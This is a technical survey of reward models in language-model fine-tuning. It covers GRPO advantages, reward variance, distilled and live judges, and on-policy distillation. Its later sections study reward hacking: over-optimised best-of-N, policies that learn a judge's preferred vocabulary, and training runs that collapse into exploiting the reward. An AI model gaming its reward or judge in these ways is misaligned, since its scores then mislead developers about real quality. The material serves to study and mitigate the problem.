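GRPO does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Every token in answer i gets the advantage

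Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in a group of eight receives a reward of 1 and the other seven receive 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The rewarded answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each of the others has −0.38. The absolute values of these advantages sum to 5.3. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the general formula for this sum as 2G√(p(1 − p)), where G is the group size and p is the share of rewarded answers. For a group of eight, the sum is largest, at 8, when half the answers are rewarded.

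If all eight answers get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations set every advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that question. A policy that succeeds one time in eight will fail all eight attempts in about 34% of groups. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), advantages can also vanish after heavy fine-tuning on example answers, because the policy then writes much the same thing each time. This can happen to a policy already trained to imitate its teacher.

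Distilled reward models output decimals, so exact ties are rare, but near-ties are also a problem. If seven answers score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the advantages are again −0.38 and 2.65. A difference that may be noise in the reward model then affects the policy as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation also has benefits. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats it as a way to adapt the step size to each question. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, the division helped most in the middle of training, especially on harder problems.

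The choice between PPO and GRPO may depend on the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) trained a policy with 125 million parameters on school mathematics. With rewards from checked answers alone, PPO reached 30.5% and GRPO 30.3%. When they added rewards from a language model, PPO reached 35.1% and GRPO 37.3%. GRPO also did better than PPO on one set of prompts in RM-Distiller's tests.

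### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Take a policy that writes two answers with equal probability. The slope of its average reward, as training shifts the log odds towards the better answer, is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

where p is the better answer's probability. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the slope is 0.2. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.005, forty times smaller, although both reward models rank the answers correctly.

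*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends this argument to language models. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores across the answers the policy is likely to write. When this variance is low, the slope is small and changes slowly, so the policy cannot quickly reach a region where it would learn faster. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for improvement in true quality as well as in the proxy reward.

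Putting all reward models on a common scale does not solve the problem, because a reward model's scores can vary widely across answers the policy never generates and still be nearly equal across the policy's own answers.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8B policy with several rewards. A larger reward model served as the gold judge and relabelled the UltraFeedback data. The researchers then trained five smaller reward models on these labels, varying the share of prompts paired with the policy's own answers instead of UltraFeedback's. Another reward kept the gold judge's ranking but reduced the gaps between its scores. The table shows three of the five reward models and both versions of the gold judge on a common scale.

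| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold judge, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even by the gold judge's scores. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model also worked better than the gold judge. After one pass, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. It correlated most strongly with the average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94.

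These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. With the learned reward models, the gold judge's scores levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

The experiment used RLOO, which compares the rewards of answers within a group but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does, which should recover some of the lost speed but also amplify noise.

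In another experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, which agrees with the lineage result of Malik and colleagues. Training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest increase in that model's own scores, but the model was too inaccurate to bring the largest gain in quality. It therefore makes sense to sample several answers per prompt from the policy before a long training run, and to check how far apart their reward scores are and whether the teacher ranks them in the same order.

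### Regression on reward differences

A reward model can also train the policy without new answers during training. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the implicit reward that any change in a policy's probabilities defines. They adjust the policy until differences in this implicit reward match differences in the reward model's scores. For two answers to the same prompt, the loss is

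[r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β · (log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))]²

This is margin regression again, but now the policy learns from the reward model, as the reward model learned from the teacher. If the reward model's scores for two answers differ by one point and β is 0.5, the loss is zero when the odds of the better answer over the worse one have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

DPO has no such stopping point, because it applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the same difference in implicit rewards. Suppose the preferred answer falls from a probability of 0.1 to 0.01 while the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. DPO's loss decreases, although the preferred answer is now ten times rarer and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. In a simplified setting, Fisch and colleagues prove that the policies with the lowest DPO loss include some that almost never write any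 preferred answer.

They also prove that regression on the true reward leads to the same best policy as the KL-penalised objective, provided the training pairs cover every possible answer. No real dataset does, so the policy can still go wrong on answers unlike those in the data. But the method is simple to run, because the developer scores each answer only once, before training, and the pairs need no preference labels of their own. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

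A single reward model may have learned a bias from its data, so Fisch and colleagues also tried using a family of reward models, to improve the policy even according to the member that scores the improvement lowest. Each training step moves the policy towards the family member it already matches best, while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. A small family may contain no good reward model, but in a very large one some member will score almost any change as worse, so the policy hardly moves.

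The team tested this on pairs of summaries with a deliberate length bias. A gold judge relabelled the data, and the team selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The family consisted of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. The gold judge tended to prefer longer summaries, so the harder case was when longer summaries won half the time or less. In that case, every version of reward distillation beat DPO, and the family generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best.

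The family of reward models worked because the policy could learn from members that didn't share the bias of its training data. However, the team knew which bias to vary, and a family made from copies of one reward model, saved at different points in its training, brought no gain. The benefit was also small on ordinary data. On a test of helpfulness, an LLM judge preferred the policy trained with a family to the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a single reward model and 64.2% for DPO.

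### Learned reward models and live judges

A live judge scores the policy's new answers during training, so it doesn't go stale as a reward model can. In 2023 experiments by Lee and colleagues, the judge gave its expected score on a scale from 1 to 10. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, yet human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. The figure was 63% for a policy trained with a reward model distilled from the much larger PaLM 2. The team did not compare the two trained policies directly, but the small live judge seems to have worked about as well as the distilled reward model.

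Shen and colleagues made the live judge cheaper by using only one token of its output. They ask an 8B model whether a solution is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In the main experiments, the reward is

p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

and any value below 0.35 becomes zero. Probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No" give a reward of 0.67. Because the judge writes no reasoning, scoring a test sample took 49 seconds, compared with 152 seconds when the same judge scored solutions against a written list of criteria.

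The team also tested a learned 6.7B-parameter reward model, trained on solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It took 56 seconds. On pairs of right and wrong GSM8K solutions, the judge was right 88.0% of the time and the reward model 87.5%. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, the judge scored 93.0% and the reward model 80.5%, another example of a reward model doing worse on unfamiliar inputs.

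Both then supplied rewards for training the 125-million-parameter policy on questions without checked answers. These are the policy's scores after PPO:

| Source of the reward | Training questions | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | 7,356 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| Live judge | The same 7,356 | 29.2 | 37.0 |
| Live judge | 385,000 | 33.1 | 44.7 |
| Learned reward model | 385,000 | 33.0 | 46.3 |
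| Both | 385,000 | 40.7 | 50.7 |
| Match with GPT-4's answers | 385,000 | 36.0 | 51.0 |

The judge did better than checked answers on GSM8K only because of the extra questions. On the same questions, it did slightly worse. The judge and the learned reward model were about equally useful, despite their different accuracy on SVAMP. Combining them added more than seven points on GSM8K, perhaps because they make different mistakes. Treating GPT-4's answers as correct worked better than using either reward alone.

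The team also trained a 0.6B reasoning model on competition mathematics, with a 9B judge. Training with the judge raised the smaller model's average score on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions from 12.4% to 15.6%. Adding checked answers with a weight of 0.1 raised it to 17.5%, but weights of 0.5 and 0.9 gave 13.3% and 16.5%. The scores don't change steadily with the weight, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Checked answers also made training more stable. Several runs without them collapsed when the policy learned to exploit its reward.

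An 8B judge that outputs one token takes about as much compute to run as a reward model of similar size, so distilling the judge into such a model would save little compute.

### Rewarding every token

A live teacher can also grade every token the policy writes, as in on-policy distillation. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), a post from Thinking Machines, compares ways of training a policy to ways of learning chess. With one reward per answer, the player learns only the result of each game. Imitating the teacher's own solutions is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the player's own moves.

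Each token receives the reward

log p_teacher(token) − log p_policy(token)

Suppose the policy gives "reflects" a probability of 0.5 in the sentence about sunsets, while the teacher gives it 0.02. The reward for writing it is log(0.02/0.5), or −3.2. If the policy gives "travels" 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the reward is 0.85. The total reward, averaged over the policy's answers, is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, so maximising it makes the policy more like the teacher.

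The teacher computes all these probabilities in one pass through the finished answer. A live judge has to read the same answer to produce a single score, so the extra detail takes little additional compute. Unlike a reward for quality, this reward is highest when the policy copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

### A test with search results

*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli, 2026) compares a teacher-derived reward with several forms of imitation. The policy is a 1B reranker, a model that improves the order of a search engine's results. The teacher is a 4B reranker already improved using GRPO with rewards from an LLM judge.

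For each query, the policy samples eight rankings, picking one document at a time with probabilities that depend on its own scores. The teacher scores each document separately, and a ranking gets a higher reward if it places the teacher's highest-scoring documents near the top. GRPO then compares the eight rankings. Every ranking contains the same documents, so the teacher needs to score each document only once, which takes much less compute than grading newly written text.

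The scores in the next table are a standard measure of the top six results, multiplied by 100. MAIR-11 contains 869 queries from 11 collections outside the training data.

| Model or training method | Familiar queries | MAIR-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Teacher | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Offline imitation of the teacher's scores | 76.1 | 72.1 |
| Offline imitation of the teacher's choices in pairs | 75.1 | 74.2 |
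| Matching the teacher's distribution on the policy's rankings | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Teacher-derived reward on the policy's rankings | 76.2 | 76.7 |

Fine-tuning on the learned reward scored 4.6 points higher on MAIR-11 than offline imitation of the teacher's scores, though the two were almost equal on familiar queries. When GRPO used rankings sampled from the teacher instead of the policy, the MAIR-11 score was 73.6. Much of the benefit therefore came from evaluating the policy's own attempts. Matching the teacher's distribution on those attempts, which is closer to on-policy distillation, did not produce the same gain.

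The learned reward consistently came out ahead, but the margin depends on the comparison, and 4.6 points is near the top of the range. The reward led the better offline method by 2.5 points. On the full benchmark of 126 tasks, it led imitation of the teacher's scores by 2.4 points and distribution matching by 1.5. Most of the comparisons used a single training run.

### Surpassing the teacher

The reranker that Prabhakar and colleagues trained scored higher than its teacher. It led by two points on the 9,861 familiar queries, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. It led by almost eight points on MAIR-11, but this is less impressive because the teacher did very badly on two of the 11 collections, and even the untrained policy had a higher average than the teacher.

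In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for language models that write out their reasoning. They have the teacher answer each question many times with little randomness, and count a final answer as correct if more than 70% of the attempts agree on it. They never ask the teacher to grade an answer, because they consider such grades unreliable.

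The policy first learns to imitate teacher solutions that reach the teacher's majority answer. A reward model built from the policy then learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, and the teacher's right solutions above the policy's. Finally, PPO trains the policy on questions it got wrong and on questions where the teacher's attempts gave different answers. The reward is −5 if a solution contains no final answer, and at most zero if its answer differs from the teacher's majority answer.

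The table gives the results for a 3B Llama policy. GSM-Plus contains altered versions of GSM8K problems.

| Teacher | Test | Teacher's score | Policy after imitation | Policy after full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| 8B | GSM-Plus | 68.2 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro | 39.9 | 31.8 | 40.0 |
| 70B | GSM8K | 93.2 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| 70B | GSM-Plus | 83.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
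| 70B | MMLU-Pro | 56.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |

The policy scored higher than only the 8B teacher, and only on two of the three tests. Its lead on GSM8K was 27 of 1,319 questions, which could be due to chance, and the result on MMLU-Pro is effectively a tie. It was still four points behind on the altered problems. A 1B policy never reached either teacher's score.

The learned reward improved on imitation in every case. A policy might outperform a teacher of similar ability because the majority answer from many attempts is often more accurate than the single attempt used for the teacher's test score, and because PPO lets the policy find solutions that the teacher did not write. Training the reward model on the policy's own solutions also helped. With the 70B teacher, a 1B policy scored 64.1% on GSM8K using this reward model, compared with 62.9% using one trained only on the teacher's solutions, although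 the second reward model also used a simpler loss.

With the 8B teacher and 3B policy, the reward model distinguished right from wrong solutions to GSM8K problems only 68% of the time, but it preferred the teacher's right solutions to the policy's 94% of the time, so it may have partly learned to recognise the teacher's style. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare.

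## Reward hacking when the scores guide search

Suppose a reward model judges 99% of a policy's answers perfectly but gives the top score of 1 to the other 1%, which are worthless. It would still pick the better answer in 98% of random pairs, but best-of-N returns a worthless answer whenever the drafts include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. If the quality of the remaining answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are:

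| N | Chance of a worthless answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

True quality peaks at about ten drafts and then falls sharply, while the score keeps rising. The policy is the same in every row, so selection alone can produce reward hacking. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

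### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring reward hacking over thousands of drafts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold judge's score.

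If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α mainly reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak gain is 1 and occurs at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 drafts. Halving β doubles the peak gain, but reaching it would take a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million drafts. A better reward model can therefore move the peak beyond any N that anyone would use, so that over-optimisation is not seen in practice.

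The team chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 drafts, and the formula then predicted the results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More training data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A 6B policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

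PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were much more similar, though PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

Random noise in the scores cannot by itself explain the decline. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point above average in quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still raises quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the training data, for which a pattern the reward model has learned no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but not at ten times the lengths found there.

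The gold judge in this experiment was a learned model of the same type as the proxies. It may share some of their errors, and the experiment cannot detect cases where its scores differ from human judgements.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Yu, Wu and Block found the same pattern using correct answers to school mathematics problems as the gold standard. Accuracy fell at large N with every reward model they plotted, including two small ones from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

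*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. Gao and colleagues had found that shape for best-of-N, so the evidence that reinforcement learning and best-of-N follow different curves is weaker than it first appeared. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality as judged by GPT-4.

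Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing rule for the amount of data. They prove that, in a simplified setting, no method can improve average quality by more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The best of n independent draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, they cannot reveal anything better than the best of the relevant ones among these. With p equal to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

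To test the rule, the team had a 70B reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, then used those labels to train reward models with 0.6B to 4B parameters. They used these smaller models to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), while a linear fit in M was poor. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted equally well. The trend held when noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was less close.

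Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which for best-of-N means roughly ten times as many drafts. Because p is unknown, the rule gives the rate at which N should grow with the data but not its starting value. Aouad and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, so they have not yet tested the rule on a trained policy.

### Search that discards the right path

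A search over steps can also fail because the scorer drops every partial solution that could still succeed. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each one the scorer keeps at least one viable partial solution with probability 0.95. The search then succeeds at most 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the policy solves the problem in 10% of independent attempts, the search can be far better than a single attempt, but it is far worse than 32 attempts, which include a correct solution 97% of the time. Eight attempts include one 57% of the time.

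Yu, Li and Wang (2025) observed this pattern with two 7B policies in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They compared beam search with repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. They guided the search with either a value model or a process reward model trained on automatic step labels. On school mathematics, search with the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method returned one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about five points at 32.

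The next table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the policies on competition mathematics. The training data contained no problems of the difficulty shown in the last row.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
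| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Compared with repeated sampling, search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, the ones it is supposed to help with. This was even though search used more computation, generating eight candidate steps for each path it kept. The team examined failed searches with the value model and found that in 77% to 89% of them the scorer had discarded every path that could still have led to the right answer.

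Coverage favours repeated sampling, however, because it leaves out the step of choosing one answer to give the user. The comparison applies most directly to tasks such as formal proofs and code with reliable tests, where a program can identify a correct solution. The process reward model's training labels were also noisy, and the team did not test larger scorers.

Selection steps kept a viable path more often when they relied less on the scores. Choosing partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the share of steps that kept one by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the problems and the temperature. Finishing each partial solution once and scoring the finished version raised it by 1.7 to 6.0 points. These tests covered only individual selection steps, so the effect on complete searches is unknown.

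### Combining reward models

Developers can try to correct for one reward model's mistakes by combining scores from several. Suppose five reward models each overrate 1% of answers, and the developer uses the median score. If their errors are independent, at least three of them overrate the same answer only about once in 100,000 answers, so best-of-256 would return such an answer about 0.25% of the time. If all five overrate the same answers, it would do so 92% of the time, the same as with a single model.

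In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how independent reward models' errors are. They pretrained a language model five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but when two from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

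The Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between scores, so the team also trained the two scores in each pair to add up to about zero, which gave the reward models a common zero point. With 3B reward models on summarisation, the answers chosen using a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models shared their pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately.

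The judge model that produced those figures was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When PaLM 2 judged the outputs instead, ensembles still beat single reward models on both summarisation and dialogue. Pretraining the ensemble members separately gave a clear further gain in best-of-N only on summarisation.

Some errors appeared in every reward model in an ensemble. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of separately pretrained models, about half the policy's helpful answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, and a policy trained to be factually consistent left out numbers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains formally that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. Averaging cancels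 independent errors but does not remove a bias that the members share.

An ensemble of distilled reward models gives limited protection against reward hacking if one teacher labelled all the data. Starting its members from different language models makes their errors more varied, but they all still learn that teacher's preference for longer answers.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can also lower the score of any answer that looks unlike the policy's usual output, on the assumption that the reward model is least reliable there. Yu, Wu and Block call their version "caution". They train a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's hidden states on ordinary answers from the policy. The predictor does worse on unusual text, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

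r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the hidden state, P is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The team trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems but also applied it to two harder benchmarks. The policy was a 3B Llama model. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Score used to select | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
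|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse. The penalty only partly fixed this, and a developer without correct answers could not tell that the reward model should be left out.

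Part of the improvement may also come from formatting. In the example that Yu, Wu and Block discuss, the reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer that ignores the required format, while the penalty most favours a short, correct answer in that format. The penalty favours familiar answers, which are not always the best, so it could also reject an unusually good one.

Larger predictors reproduced the hidden states more accurately but detected unusual answers less well. Accuracy at N = 512 was 78% to 80% with larger predictors, compared with 81% to 82% with lightweight ones. When the team replaced the hidden states with the output of a random network, a common choice in earlier work on exploration, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%.

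### Stopping before the peak

If quality peaks at some N, the simplest defence is to find that N and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues do this with HedgeTune. A gold judge grades a sample of the policy's answers once, and the algorithm ranks these answers by their proxy scores. We know how best-of-N changes the probability of each rank, so the same sample can be used to estimate average quality for every N. HedgeTune then finds the N where average quality stops rising. It can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-N, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer.

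Khalaf and colleagues argue that the curve of quality against N has at most one turning point, which makes the peak easy to find. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it also requires that quality change direction at most once as the score increases. If the top 1% of answers by score are worthless except for an excellent top millionth, best-of-N improves, then gets much worse, and eventually improves again. Such cases may be rare, but it is sensible to check several values of N.

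In a synthetic test, the proxy was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Other tests used 44-million-parameter reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where hacking occurred, tuning either N or the temperature avoided the decline in true reward. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, it was best to ignore it and use the original policy.

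The method's accuracy depends on the graded sample. If 1% of answers are worthless but score highest, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimated curve would show no decline. For a distilled reward model, the teacher is the natural choice to grade the sample, but its grades cannot reveal its own errors. Using a single N for all prompts is also a compromise, since the best N can differ between prompts.

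### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that even the ideal N can leave best-of-N short of what is possible. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the policy's own answers, and let C be the coverage coefficient, which is small when the policy already gives good answers a reasonable probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most about

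C · log(1/ε)/N + ε · √N

Generating more drafts shrinks the first term, because the set is more likely to include a good answer, but enlarges the second, because the reward model's errors have more chances to affect which draft is chosen. In the opening example, ε is 0.1, so the second term is 0.4 at N = 16 and 0.8 at N = 64.

With the best choice of N, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. The ideal limit is proportional to ε. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the ideal limit shrinks by a factor of 1,000, but the best-of-N limit shrinks by a factor of only 100. Best-of-N comes close to the ideal when no answer is much rarer under the original policy than under the comparison policy, which is a demanding condition.

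Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies the original probability of each answer by

max(0, (r − τ)/b)

where b sets the degree of caution and the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers below the threshold never win, and above it the weight grows only in proportion to the score. In the opening example, a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to b = 0.022. Worthless answers then make up 9% of the output and average quality is 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 that best-of-N reaches at its peak. Extra drafts make the sampling more exact but do not push the output any further towards the worthless answers.

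Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with several policies. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N improved and then declined, while that of the pessimistic method levelled off. The developer still has to choose b, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. Yu, Wu and Block point out that, for most combinations of policy and reward model, the method struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The method therefore mainly protects against choosing an N that is far too large.

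### The same proxy through weights, selection and prompts

A developer can optimise the same score by fine-tuning the policy's weights, by selecting among its answers or by rewriting its prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the three in an exact calculation with five possible answers:

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
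|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, while proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi models fine-tuning as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, selection as best-of-N with up to 4,096 drafts, and prompting as a limited shift of probability along one fixed direction. The original policy's average quality is 0.31.

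With proxy A, average quality under the fine-tuning formula rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty. Selection peaks at 0.68 with about eight drafts, then falls to 0.10 as answer e comes to dominate the selections. Prompting ends at 0.60 because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on answer e. With proxy B, all three methods make the policy worse from the start, and prompting ends at 0.04 despite its limited range.

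Which answers the proxy overrates therefore matters as much as which method is used. A small change to the policy can do more harm than a large one if it moves the policy towards an overrated answer, so the KL divergence alone is not enough to identify the safest method. The numbers illustrate the argument but do not estimate real risks, because the calculation involves no language models and probabilities on real prompts do not shift along one fixed line.

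Wahi cites a case of reward hacking through a prompt in a production system. An automatic revision to the prompt taught the policy to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. A person can notice such a change by reading the revised prompt, but if a policy learns a similar habit through fine-tuning, the habit shows up only in its answers.

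## Reward hacking when the scores drive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can exploit flaws in the reward model that selection would almost never reach. Suppose one in 100,000 of a policy's answers triggers an error in the reward model and gets the top score. Best-of-16 returns such an answer about once in 6,000 questions, and that rate stays the same because selection doesn't change the policy. A training run that samples a million answers produces about ten of them even at the initial rate, and rewarding each one makes the next more likely, so the policy may eventually write little else.

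### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was both the teacher and the gold judge, and graded answers with whole numbers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters, on about 164,000 graded examples.

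The non-reasoning judges learned to output the grade directly. They are close relatives of a distilled reward model, because the policy's reward was the expected score over the ten possible grades. The reasoning judges had two stages of training. They began by imitating the teacher's written reasoning along with its grades. GRPO then rewarded them for giving a grade ŝ close to the teacher's grade s:

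r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

If the teacher gave a 7, a judge received a reward of 0.99 for giving a 6 and 0.56 for giving a 1. An output without a valid grade received −1. The GRPO stage mainly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly. It reduced the share of malformed outputs, such as those that repeated themselves or never stopped, from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

The judges then supplied rewards for fine-tuning three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. In nearly every run, the scores from the judge used in training rose towards 9. With the non-reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose at first and then collapsed for all three policies. Larger judges delayed the collapse and generally allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the collapse. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising,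 slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. A 1.7B reasoning judge only made the decline less severe.

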